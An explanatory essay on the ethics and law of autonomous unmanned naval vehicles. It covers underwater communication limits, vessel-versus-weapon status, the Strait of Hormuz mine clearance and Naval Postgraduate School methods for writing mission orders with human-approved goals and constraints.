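# The ethics of keeping autonomous unmanned naval vehicles within their orders

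## Unmanned naval vehicles, their orders and why they must act alone

An unmanned naval vehicle is a boat or submersible that operates with nobody aboard. Navies call the floating kind an unmanned surface vehicle (USV) and the diving kind an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV). They use both to hunt mines, track submarines and watch shipping, and some surface vehicles now carry out attacks. Much of this work happens where no person can reach the vehicle in time to correct it. During that work it needs autonomy, the capacity to choose its actions without human input, and orders that specify in advance what it may and may not do.

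Orders written before a mission can fail to cover what happens during it. *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) describes a UUV trailing an enemy submarine that tries to escape by illegally entering a marine preserve. The UUV must either break the same prohibition by following or lose the submarine. A human captain could weigh these outcomes or ask for instructions. The paper's proposed design, developed at the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, has the vehicle either abandon the mission and return to base or flag the decision for human commanders. This is a mild case, because the designers anticipated the preserve. No one may have planned for a fishing boat adrift in the search area or a warship of unknown nationality, and the vehicle then has only the instructions people wrote before it left.

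### Kinds of vehicle

Size largely determines what a vehicle can carry and how long it can stay away. ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication on US government contracting, describes craft at both ends of the size range.

| Kind | Example | Size | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable UUV | REMUS 300 | Two people can carry it | Mine hunting, seabed survey |
| Extra-large UUV | Orca | 85 feet, 85 tons | Surveillance, covert minelaying, seabed warfare |
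| Small USV | Corsair | 24 feet | Surveillance, one-way attack |
| Medium USV | Sea Hunter, Seahawk | About 135 feet | Tracking submarines, scouting for crewed ships |

A Corsair can carry about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles. Orca leaves from a pier and needs no mother ship. Marine Technology News' *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (2026) describes a larger surface vessel, a 190-foot autonomous ship under construction for the US Navy. Underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy, are among the slowest vehicles, and one type gathers ocean data for up to a month at a time.

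That last example comes from *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas 2016), an early philosophical treatment of these vehicles. (Lucas also co-wrote the NPS paper, so the two are not independent sources where they agree.) Sparrow and Lucas favor leaving the crew ashore partly to spare people notoriously dangerous submarine work, and partly because a submersible without people can be smaller and quieter and need not surface for oxygen or return to port to change crews.

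Sparrow and Lucas also ask whether an armed, autonomous USV or UUV is a vessel or a weapon, which affects everything a navy orders it to do. They report that legal opinion leans towards treating autonomous craft above a certain size as vessels in their own right, and remotely piloted ones as extensions of the ship that steers them. A vessel has a duty to avoid collisions, tell friend from neutral and help people in the water. If the craft is a vessel, it must have the abilities those duties require, but if it is a weapon, the person who launches it must make sure that its use meets them. Sparrow and Lucas leave the question open, and later events have not made it easier to answer. In June 2026 a Corsair recovered two downed American aviators from the Gulf of Oman, and in July US forces used three Corsairs as one-way attack drones against an Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas.

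### Remote control, supervision and working alone

Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle continuously over a live link and can no longer steer it if the link fails. A vehicle under supervised autonomy steers itself while a person watches its reports and can step in. The U.S. Department of War's *USV Swarm Demonstrates Maritime Security Capabilities During Exercise Salaknib 26* describes a clear example of supervised autonomy from the Philippines in 2026. Soldiers spread a group of small USVs across Casiguran Sound to screen an arriving supply vessel. The boats navigated by themselves, looked for possible threats and reported what they detected to people ashore in near real time.

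The third condition is operation without contact, in which the vehicle carries out its orders while nobody can watch or intervene. One vehicle may pass through all three conditions in a single mission. For example, an operator steers it out of harbour, a supervisor follows it to the edge of radio coverage, and it then dives and loses contact.

Writers on weapons say a human is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they watch and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these phrases to categories in US policy. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human in the loop, engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with a human on the loop, selects targets itself, but the human can intervene. An autonomous weapon, once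 activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

All of these terms concern the use of force, not steering. A vehicle may cross an ocean unaided and still need a person's approval before it fires. The governing US policy, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), does not apply to unarmed craft, however independently they travel. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no US policy requires a human in the loop, although that is the rule people most often attribute to the directive.

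The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A vehicle out of contact can't get that input, so its only option is to break off. This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum led to a 90-day review of the directive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026.

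### Why contact fails at sea

Radio, which links an aerial drone to its pilot, barely works under water. Seawater conducts electricity, so it quickly absorbs radio waves. Blue-green light travels further and can carry a lot of data, but only over short distances. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), sound is the only means of wireless communication beyond about 100 metres.

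Sound is slow. It moves through water at about 1,500 metres a second, which *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) puts at 200,000 times slower than radio through air. The delay in one direction is simply the distance divided by that speed:

*t* = *d* / 1,500 m/s

An acoustic message takes nearly 7 seconds to travel 10 kilometres underwater and 67 seconds to travel 100. At the longer distance, a question and its answer take more than two minutes, during which a submarine moving at 10 knots covers nearly 700 metres. These delays complicate any control that depends on feedback, as *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) explains, and they make it impossible to steer a vehicle around an obstacle by acoustic link at long range.

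Sound also carries little. In the idealized case, the data rate *R* of a link depends on its bandwidth *B* (the width of the band of frequencies it uses) and on *γ*, the ratio of signal to noise at the receiver:

*R* = *B* log₂(1 + *γ*)

Water absorbs high-frequency sound over shorter distances than low-frequency sound, so long-range links can use only a narrow band of low frequencies. Signals between 1 and 10 kilohertz can reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres, at tens to hundreds of bits a second. Between 10 and 100 kilohertz, the rate rises to kilobits a second and the range falls to a few kilometres. At 100 bits a second, a picture compressed to 100 kilobytes would take more than two hours to send. Real channels perform worse than theory predicts, because temperature, salinity and pressure bend the path of the sound. *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) also lists Doppler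 shifts and echoes arriving by several paths as problems that modem designers must deal with.

By these figures, a submersible in the marine preserve could use an acoustic modem to send "target has entered a prohibited area, advise", which fits into a few bytes. The sonar record that a careful commander would want to see before deciding is too large to send this way. Even the short message is risky, because any transmission may reveal the submersible's presence and position, and its usefulness depends on keeping both secret. Surfacing to use a radio avoids the limits of sending data through water, but not the risk of detection. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that an effective unmanned submersible must be able to operate autonomously.

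Submerged vehicles also lose satellite navigation, because it relies on radio signals. ExecutiveGov describes a US programme, the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform, that calls for vehicles that can travel more than 1,000 nautical miles and dive below 200 metres without GPS. Such a vehicle can follow an order to stay out of a preserve only as reliably as it can estimate its position.

The problem is milder for USVs because radio works on the surface, so a human can more easily stay in or on the loop. But a USV far from shore depends on satellites or relays, which an enemy can jam, and a warship trying to stay hidden may not want its escorts transmitting. Distance makes all of this worse. Shephard Media's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, cautioned in October 2026 against expecting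 Ukraine's successes with uncrewed systems to transfer easily to a theatre where they must cross 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific.

### What a naval order contains

Once an unmanned vehicle loses contact, no human is in or on the loop, and humans control it only through what they gave it beforehand. This is mainly its mission orders, the human-approved statement of what it is to do, what it must not do, and what follows each outcome. These orders must be more explicit than those given to a crewed ship, whose captain will fill any gaps sensibly. Brutzman and colleagues want mission orders that the humans who bear legal responsibility can first read and understand, and that a robot can then execute reliably.

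Rules of engagement accompany the mission and are a military's directives on when and how its units may use force. They are often stricter than the law, for reasons of policy or diplomacy, so two ships with the same task may have different permissions to shoot.

The law of armed conflict, the body of treaty and custom that binds all sides in a war, takes precedence over both. Two of its principles matter most for autonomous vehicles. Distinction requires that a force attack only military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects. Brutzman and colleagues treat economy of force, which limits an attack to the force its objective requires, as part of proportionality. The two are better kept separate, because a commander might use the smallest charge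 that will sink a ship and still do excessive harm to the civilians aboard.

The first of these duties is easier to meet at sea. There are fewer potential targets than on land, radar and sonar distinguish military from civilian craft fairly well, and very few civilian submarines resemble military ones. Brutzman and colleagues even call the underwater world relatively free of moral hazard, because trawlers are easy to locate and seabed installations are charted. That is truer of the open ocean than of a crowded strait. Sparrow and Lucas also stress that recognizing a warship does not establish whose it is or whether its crew has surrendered.

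Someone must be accountable for what an unmanned vehicle does. In law, command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine fits a machine badly because it assumes a subordinate who can commit a crime. Navies also use the term more broadly to mean that a commander answers for what a unit does under orders, even out of sight. The NPS researchers rely on this broader sense. They propose that a senior officer or mission specialist approve the orders after testing and accept legal accountability for errors in them.

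### What navies field at the end of 2026

The question has become pressing because the US Navy now has many more unmanned vehicles. In *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year*, Fletcher (2026) quotes Captain Garrett Miller, commander of the navy's surface development group, as saying that the number of small USVs grew from four to hundreds in 2025. Miller also announced three new USV divisions and said that Seahawk and Sea Hunter would no longer be experimental. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that in October 2026 a medium USV sailed with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group and the acting navy secretary confirmed that UUVs had cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz.

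ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that the navy has chosen three firms to build ten medium USVs each, at an average of $40 million a vessel. The choice followed sea trials that covered long-duration running and autonomous navigation under the international collision regulations. Defense Daily's *2028 Target for U.S. Navy to Receive 30 MUSVs* gives the end of 2028 as the target for fielding all thirty. A May 2026 plan funds two Orca underwater vehicles in fiscal 2027 and sixteen through fiscal 2031.

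Outside the United States, Ukraine has the most combat experience with such craft. Keating writes in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles* that Ukraine's sea drones, together with missiles, sharply reduced Russia's presence in the Black Sea.

The number of vehicles is little guide to how much they decide for themselves. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) reports the maker's claim that Sea Hunter ran autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles during the RIMPAC exercise of 2026. The distance alone does not show how often a supervisor stepped in, or whether the vessel met a situation its orders did not cover.

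### Freedom to finish and limits to answer for

Orders for such a vehicle must meet two conflicting needs. The vehicle needs enough freedom to finish the mission when it cannot ask for help, and its commander needs limits tight enough to answer for whatever happens within them.

A rule that the vehicle must turn back at the preserve's boundary is easy to defend afterwards, but an enemy who learns of it can escape any pursuer by crossing the line. Letting the vehicle follow keeps the submarine within reach, but makes the commander answerable for an intrusion that no person on the scene judged worthwhile.

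Brutzman and colleagues find it reassuring that human units already work under orders and rules of engagement with only loose supervision. Their claim that such units manage "without ethical quandaries" is too strong, because crews do meet quandaries and get through them with judgement and experience that no one has yet put into a vehicle. The comparison is a good reason to give vehicles orders in the form that navies already use, but a weaker reason to expect those orders to be enough.

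Tight limits also reduce an autonomous vehicle's military value. One way to avoid firing on a neutral warship would be to let the vehicle attack only ships that are themselves firing. Sparrow and Lucas find that this rule would significantly reduce the vehicle's usefulness, especially for strikes and for closing an area to the enemy.

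## Deciding which missions to give an unmanned vehicle

A commander first has to decide whether to send an unmanned vehicle and what task to give it. This choice largely determines how much harm is possible. Whether its orders are careful or careless, a vehicle mapping the seabed can do little damage, while an armed one in a shipping lane can do serious damage.

### Sparing crews in the Strait of Hormuz

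The most obvious reason to send an unmanned vehicle is that it has no crew aboard who could be killed. Sparrow and Lucas write that taking people out of submersibles wherever possible is arguably a moral imperative. This reasoning fits mine clearance best, because a crewed minehunter has to work in or near mined water.

Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. Before then, about a fifth of the world's oil and gas had passed through the strait. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced the clearance mission in *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). It said the mission began on 11 April, when two destroyers passed through the strait, and that underwater drones would join within days. The US Navy had recently retired most of its dedicated minesweepers and, according to JINSA's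 *U.S. Turns To Drones After Retiring Minesweepers To Reopen Strait of Hormuz*, now relied on a smaller fleet of unmanned systems.

The vehicles mainly searched for mines, covering the seabed in a grid and using high-resolution sonar to tell possible mines from debris. According to Stephen N R's *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, divers then went out in an inflatable boat, mostly at night, approached the object, attached an explosive charge and detonated it. Robotic craft could also destroy mines, but a retired US Navy captain quoted in World Israel News' *Navy SEALs carried out secret operation in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) said that a diver usually still has to get into the water and approach the mine.

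The Hormuz operation therefore gives a stronger reason to spare crews from searching for mines than from disposing of them. It lasted four months under threat from missiles and drones, with no reported US casualties. That is a good result, although nobody knows how many people crewed minesweepers would have lost.

It is also hard to know when such a mission has succeeded. Schuler (2026) reports in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz* that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, declared the established shipping lanes clear on 27 August. That same day, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to shipping, said that drifting or uncharted mines might remain in and near those lanes.

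Simple arithmetic explains the caution. If each sonar pass finds a fraction *p* of the mines present, and the passes are independent, then after *k* passes over *M* mines the expected number missed is

*M*(1 − *p*)^*k*

The International Maritime Organization estimated in June that Iran had placed about 80 mines in key lanes. If each pass independently found nine in ten of the remaining mines, the first would leave about 8, the second about 1, and the third probably none. But real passes are not independent, because mud that hides a mine from one sonar pass will probably hide it from the next. Late in October Cooper said that the main routes remained clear. Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards demanded proof.

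### Missions nobody would order with a crew aboard

Commanders may also send unmanned vehicles too readily. Brutzman and colleagues partly accept the criticism that aerial drones make it feasible to carry out missions nobody would otherwise attempt, and so cause civilian deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Naval planners have the same incentive. In Asia Today's *美해군, 호르무즈 해협 기뢰 제거에 해상 드론 투입*, a Korean report on the Hormuz clearance, Scott Savitz of the research organisation RAND explains that sending unmanned craft into danger is less of a burden because navies can replace lost ones immediately. This is a clear advantage in a minefield, but near a rival's naval base it could tempt a commander to risk other people's safety.

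A rough model shows when the objection matters. Suppose a navy would run *N* missions with crews, each with an expected harm *c* to the crew and *o* to everyone else. Without crews, it runs a larger number, *N*′, and the harm to crews disappears. Total harm falls only if

*N*′*o* < *N*(*c* + *o*), or equivalently *N*′/*N* < 1 + *c*/*o*

In mine hunting, the danger falls mostly on the crew, so *c*/*o* is large and the navy can run many more missions before total harm rises. But if an armed patrol among merchant ships endangers outsiders twice as much as the crew, total harm rises once the number of patrols grows by more than half. The model leaves out what the missions achieve, which may justify the harm from an extra mission. But harm to outsiders grows with every added mission unless the vehicles endanger them less than the crews they replace did.

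A commander can test a mission by asking whether it would be acceptable with sailors aboard. Using an unmanned vehicle removes the objection that sailors would be in danger, but not the objection that the mission would be unlawful or would provoke a fight.

Provocation is a particular concern for uncrewed craft. Sparrow and Lucas argue that a coastal state has reason to find them more threatening than crewed ships, because other states will be more willing to send them where they may draw fire. They also cite the legal scholar Rob McLaughlin, who allows that a foreign unmanned underwater vehicle submerged in territorial waters might be a serious enough affront to justify armed force.

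One can also argue the reverse, because sinking an unmanned vehicle kills nobody and so puts less pressure on the government that loses it to retaliate. But the other side then has less reason to hold its fire. Sparrow and Lucas base their view on an assumption about how states will behave, not on a record of incidents, so the overall effect on escalation remains uncertain. The danger is clearer with small armed craft, because a defender who sees a Corsair approaching may have to decide whether to shoot before knowing whether its mission is surveillance or attack.

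### A vessel or a weapon

Whether an armed vehicle is a vessel or a weapon affects where a navy may send it. A vessel has navigation rights. Sparrow and Lucas report the view of Andrew Henderson, a US Navy officer, that an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) may operate freely on the high seas and in an exclusive economic zone. This zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, and the coastal state controls the resources in it. The UUV must show due regard for other vessels and pose no threat to the coastal state's territory. It may also stay submerged while passing through an international strait.

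The rules are stricter closer to shore. In the territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, Henderson would require a UUV to travel on the surface with lights and sound signals. It could use only the right of innocent passage, which covers transit that does not harm the coastal state's peace or security. This effectively rules out secret surveys near a foreign coast.

A vessel also has duties. The collision regulations require it to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", which suggests a person, but Sparrow and Lucas see no reason to reject a machine that avoids collisions as well as a person does. Larger armed vehicles might also need some means of helping people in the water, which torpedoes are not required to have.

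If the vehicle is a weapon, these duties fall on the person who launches it. Sparrow and Lucas illustrate the difference between a weapon and a vessel with an enemy ship that surrenders. If a crewed submarine fired its torpedo before the surrender, the sinking is a tragedy but not a crime. Firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. An autonomous vehicle classed as a vessel would therefore have to recognize surrender, while one classed as a weapon might not. Sparrow and Lucas suspect that having launched before the surrender is a weaker excuse when days, rather than hours, pass between launch and attack.

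Calling the vehicle a weapon also brings restrictions. The law prohibits torpedoes that do not sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run, and drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour. If the one-hour limit applied to unmanned vehicles, one built to wait for weeks before attacking could not meet it.

A navy might want an unmanned vehicle to have a vessel's freedom of movement but only a weapon's lighter duties. This is hard to defend, because a vessel's duties help to make its freedom tolerable to others. The navy could instead classify the vehicle by what it is doing. A Corsair on patrol would count as a vessel until a person committed it to a one-way attack, and would then be a weapon for which that person was responsible. This works less well for a UUV that both patrols and chooses its own targets, because no person commits it to a particular attack.

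### Warship status and the captured glider

A vehicle may be a vessel without being a warship, a distinction that matters because only warships may exercise belligerent rights, such as attacking an enemy or stopping merchant ships to inspect them. Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* quotes the definition in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). A warship must

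- belong to a state's armed forces and bear its external marks
- be under the command of a commissioned officer whose name is on the service list
- have a crew under regular armed forces discipline.

On a plain reading, an unmanned vehicle fails the last condition. Its defenders can reply that a disciplined crew may operate it from shore, but this is less convincing the more decisions the vehicle makes itself. *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems* (2017) finds it unclear whether such craft are ships under the convention and unlikely that they are warships.

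US guidance is more permissive. The U.S. Navy's current position, given in its *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) and summarized in Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, is that unmanned systems can operate independently as ships and make any internationally lawful use of the seas. *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, by Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues, goes further by accepting that states may commission unmanned warships with immunity and with navigational and belligerent rights, according to Defense One (2023). Its authors come from six countries and aim to state the law as it is. However, the US Naval War College published the manual and was also the primary reviewer of the navy's handbook, so the agreement between the two documents is weaker evidence of an international consensus than it first appears.

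The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* describes considerable opposition among experts updating the San Remo Manual, an older guide to the law of naval warfare, to giving some unmanned systems warship status. Without that status, the vehicles could not lawfully carry out attacks. SCSPI's *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, a commentary published by a Beijing research group, objects that the US handbook tries to create law by treating sea drones as warships.

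Putting people aboard an unmanned vehicle does not necessarily settle which missions to give it. Lawfare reports that the US Navy's unmanned ships Ranger and Mariner have each had a civilian master mariner on the bridge. A civilian is neither a commissioned officer nor a sailor under military discipline.

Sovereign immunity protects a state's ship from boarding, seizure and legal proceedings by other states. Under UNCLOS it covers warships and other ships that a government uses only for non-commercial purposes. McLaughlin finds it a stretch to call unmanned naval craft warships, but he would give them immunity as government ships in non-commercial use.

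China tested this protection in December 2016. A US Navy survey ship, the Bowditch, was recovering an underwater glider about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines when a Chinese naval vessel launched a small boat and took it. The Bowditch asked for it back by radio, and the Chinese ship acknowledged the message but kept the glider. The Pentagon called the seizure unlawful and the glider a "sovereign immune vessel". China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering passing ships. China returned the glider five days after taking it.

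The US claim required the glider to be a vessel, though not a warship. Vessel status is hard to establish for a small, slow instrument carrier, especially since the legal opinion that Sparrow and Lucas report favors it only above a certain size. The United States could more easily have argued that the glider was government property and that China had no right to keep it. China avoided the legal question by describing the glider as an unidentified device, so its return did not establish that China accepted the glider's immunity.

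A legal claim cannot physically protect a small vehicle, and in this case an unarmed survey ship nearby could not either. Before sending a small vehicle into disputed waters, a navy should assume that a rival may capture it and any data stored on it. The incident also fits the argument that losing an unmanned craft is unlikely to start a fight, though an unarmed glider is an easy case for that argument.

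### Armed vehicles and freedom of navigation

The high seas belong to no state, and ships may use them if they respect other ships' freedom to do the same. An unarmed vehicle can meet this condition by reliably avoiding collisions, but an armed autonomous vehicle must also avoid attacking the wrong ship. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that an armed vehicle should have freedom of navigation only if it can tell lawful from unlawful targets as well as a human would in similar circumstances.

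Sparrow and Lucas argue that making accidental attacks extremely unlikely may not be enough, because freedom of navigation still suffers if merchant ships avoid an area because armed autonomous vehicles are operating there. Freedom of navigation exists to sustain commerce, which depends on whether owners are willing to send ships, so their beliefs about the danger may matter as much as its actual size. Sparrow and Lucas draw a comparison with the law on drifting mines, which are not acceptable just because a given mine is unlikely to hit a given ship.

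One might object that navies should not have to plan around such an irrational fear. Sparrow and Lucas answer that the fear may express a moral judgment that only people should decide to kill. That is plausible, but it makes their argument depend partly on the larger dispute over whether autonomous killing is wrong in itself. Caution may be reasonable even without that judgment, because a shipowner may have no good way to check a navy's claim that its vehicles are reliable.

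CAPTOR, a US weapon in use since 1979, is the best evidence against Sparrow and Lucas's worry. It is moored underwater, listens for enemy submarines and launches a torpedo without further human input. It has caused no great international protest. Sparrow and Lucas give three reasons to be cautious about this precedent: CAPTOR stays in one place, an anti-submarine weapon poses little threat to surface ships, and it had killed no civilians by the time they wrote.

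Events in Hormuz support the premise that fear can close a waterway. Stephen N R reports that war-risk insurance rose to as much as ten times its prewar price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker, although maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes. Schuler reports an average of 138 transits a day in 2025, while US forces facilitated 37 over two days in late August. But shipowners also had to consider missiles, aerial drones and a blockade, so these figures do not isolate the effect of mines, let alone autonomous vehicles.

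The later patrols suggest that it matters whose vehicles they are. Cooper said in October that he had seen dozens of merchant ships in the strait and a squadron of sea drones patrolling to help defend it. Those ships had reason to think the drones were there to protect them, whereas a neutral ship passing through an area where a hostile navy's vehicles hunt for targets would not.

Sparrow and Lucas expect the international community to permit armed autonomous vehicles eventually, as it did submarines. This prediction is about military pressure and does not show that their objection is wrong. They also think such weapons should reliably become harmless on instruction or after a set period. For a vehicle that may be out of contact, the time limit is safer because an instruction might never arrive.

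### How empty is the undersea?

Brutzman and colleagues offer another reason to worry less about underwater missions. They claim that there is little civilian traffic underwater that a vehicle might harm, apart from an occasional whale, marine sanctuary, drift net or deep-sea explorer. If so, a navy can send UUVs on missions that it would not trust to an autonomous vehicle on a city street.

The claim is strong as far as people are concerned, because few civilians travel underwater. Sparrow and Lucas note that the few civilian submarines tend to work around oil rigs and seabed cables. But a navy may also want to survey or attack these places, so it cannot ignore civilian submarines just because they are rare.

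The claim about moving traffic does not cover cables, because they stay in place. A chart of them helps only if the vehicle knows its own position. If a submerged vehicle's estimate of its position drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be off by half a nautical mile after 100 nautical miles. An error that size may not matter if the vehicle is only listening, but it matters a great deal if the vehicle is placing an explosive charge. Charts may also omit military cables.

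Fishing is a harder case than the paper suggests. A UUV can detect a working trawler by its noise, but the net trails well behind the boat. A drift net makes no engine noise, and a small boat with its engine off may be just as quiet. A vehicle that gets caught in a net may be lost or may damage someone's livelihood, and one that surfaces beneath a boat could injure the people aboard.

The greatest risk with an armed UUV is that it will mistake a neutral submarine for an enemy. Sonar may identify a submarine's class but not its nationality. India and Vietnam, for example, both operate Russian-designed Kilo-class submarines. Sparrow and Lucas point out that identifying an enemy may require knowledge of a vessel's past movements and present behaviour. Operating in an empty stretch of ocean does not remove the risk, because the only other submarine there may be neutral.

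Marine life also deserves more attention than the paper's passing mention of whales. Researchers have linked some naval sonar to mass strandings of beaked whales, and underwater explosions can kill animals nearby. Sparrow and Lucas stress that environmental damage is hard to predict at sea, where currents spread debris and ecosystems interact in complex ways. Precautions can also conflict with each other. They suggest that an unmanned submersible might have to use active sonar to identify a target, but sonar used to protect a neutral crew could harm whales.

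The claim that the undersea is empty therefore makes a good case for delegating quiet, unarmed work in open water. It supports delegating armed missions much less, and it doesn't support delegating missions to unmanned surface vehicles at all, because they share the surface with everyone else.

### Comparing four tasks

These considerations apply differently to survey, mine hunting, trailing a submarine and armed patrol. The table covers vehicles that are not under remote control.

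| Task | What is left to the vehicle | What an error may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Route, depth and avoiding obstacles | A lost or captured vehicle, or an inaccurate chart |
| Mine hunting | Covering the area and picking out suspicious objects | A ship hits a missed mine, or a diver takes a needless risk |
| Trailing a submarine | Which contact to follow, how closely and how far | A collision, an intrusion into foreign waters or a military response |
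| Armed patrol | Which craft seem hostile and, if orders allow, when to attack | Civilian deaths, or an attack on a neutral warship |

Survey is the easiest task to justify in permitted waters, because if the vehicle collects poor data, people can usually notice later and send it back. In disputed waters, the main risk comes from how a rival interprets the visit, and better software will do little to reduce that risk.

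Errors in mine hunting do much more harm, but people can catch some of them. An analyst can review the sonar images before a diver enters the water, and another vehicle with a different sensor can repeat the search before ships use the lane. False alarms are easier to correct than missed mines because they give people something to inspect. A navy should therefore prefer a vehicle that reports too many objects, unless it leads to so many needless dives that they become a serious danger.

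Armed patrol has the worst immediate consequences, since no later review can undo an attack. Sparrow and Lucas also think autonomous weapons are unlikely to be able to search or capture merchant ships, which makes them a poor fit for tasks such as enforcing a blockade. But a vehicle patrolling on the surface can often keep a radio link, so a navy may be able to have it keep watch while a person decides whether to fire.

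Trailing a submarine is less deadly if the vehicle is unarmed, but it leaves more to the vehicle's judgement because the enemy chooses the route and can deliberately lead its pursuer towards a marine preserve, a busy fishing ground or another country's waters. A UUV may also have to stay out of contact with its commander to avoid detection. A commander who would want to approve such turns should use a surface vehicle that can keep in contact, or a crewed submarine.

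## Writing orders as goals, branches and limits

After choosing a mission, a commander needs orders that an unmanned vehicle can carry out without further help. The most fully developed method of writing them comes from Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee at NPS. They divide a mission into goals, which are tasks whose end the vehicle can recognize, and name the next step for every way a goal can end. They also set constraints, which are conditions that must hold while the vehicle pursues a goal or throughout the mission.

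### Ethical limits as part of ordinary orders

Brutzman and colleagues argue that ethical tasking modifies ordinary tasking and doesn't require a new kind of reasoning. They examined many crewed and uncrewed missions and concluded that most ethical decisions consist of following limits on action. A captain sent to search an area already has to keep clear of other ships, stay out of some waters and ask permission for some acts. A vehicle can receive the same order with the same limits, so on this view it doesn't need to make ethical judgments itself.

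They contrast this with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an armed machine that would reason morally for itself, with a programmed counterpart of guilt to moderate its use of force. Nobody had built such a machine when they wrote, and they doubted that it would behave consistently enough for an officer to answer for it.

The group had tried something closer to machine reasoning in the 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), which the missile maker Raytheon paid for, describes Phoenix, a six-foot underwater vehicle whose top-level software stood in for a submarine's commander. The software used formal logic to infer from rules and facts how to carry out the mission. Phoenix performed well at sea, but the researchers realized that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. A contradiction hidden among the rules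 could make the vehicle's behaviour unpredictable. For its successor, Aries, they used finite-state logic, in which the vehicle is always in one of a fixed number of situations and people have chosen the next step from each. This let them check every possible outcome before a mission.

Sea trials of Phoenix and Aries showed that the general design can run a real vehicle, but they didn't test ethical constraints, because neither vehicle's mission software had any.

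The NPS argument is convincing for limits that people already know how to state, but it doesn't cover unforeseen situations in which a captain would use judgement. If people wave from a boat that no order mentions, the vehicle will respond only if the boat happens to trigger some other constraint. For the vehicle to operate without moral reasoning, people ashore must foresee more of the situations it could meet.

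### Three requirements

The NPS researchers hold that operators can answer for a vehicle's conduct only if they are in a position to understand it, and therefore to control it. They derive three requirements from this:

1. The operator fully understands the orders, including how the mission moves from one goal to the next in all foreseeable circumstances.
2. The orders mean the same to the operator and the vehicle, and nothing can change that meaning between approval and execution.
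3. The orders consist entirely of behaviours and constraints that people trust the vehicle to handle.

The first requirement limits how complicated orders can be. A plan with hundreds of branches may be logically sound and still fail because the officer who signs it cannot understand it.

The second rules out showing the officer a readable summary while the vehicle runs something else, even if a competent engineer translated one into the other. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) describes a looser, earlier procedure from the same group. Specialists recoded the approved orders in stages until a robot could run them, with one named person accountable for each stage. This makes errors traceable but doesn't prevent them.

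The third requirement is that a vehicle can do its task, such as searching an area, and can also recognize when it has finished, when it cannot finish, and when it is about to break a constraint. A vehicle that can't detect small boats can't follow an order to stay 1,000 metres from them, however clear the order is.

### The Rational Behavior Model

The NPS researchers use a control design called the Rational Behavior Model, which they introduced in 1993, to decide which parts of a mission belong in the orders. Its three levels are modelled on the chain of command in a crewed submarine.

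| Level | Submarine counterpart | What it decides | During a search of Area A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Which goal comes next | Orders the search and waits for its outcome |
| Tactical | Watch officers | How to pursue the goal | Plans the path and search pattern, avoids obstacles, checks constraints |
| Execution | Junior crew | How to move the controls | Sets the rudder, diving planes and propeller speed |

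The mission orders operate at the strategic level, which works only with symbols. This level does not track time or position continuously and receives no sonar data. After ordering a search, it waits for the tactical level to report how the search ended, then looks up the next goal.

This makes the strategic level simple enough for an officer to read, but leaves the hardest judgements to the tactical level. The tactical level tracks the vehicle's surroundings and is the first to detect that a constraint may be broken. It also has considerable freedom in how it searches. In open water it might follow parallel lines, while in unmapped water with obstacles it might advance cell by cell and back out of dead ends.

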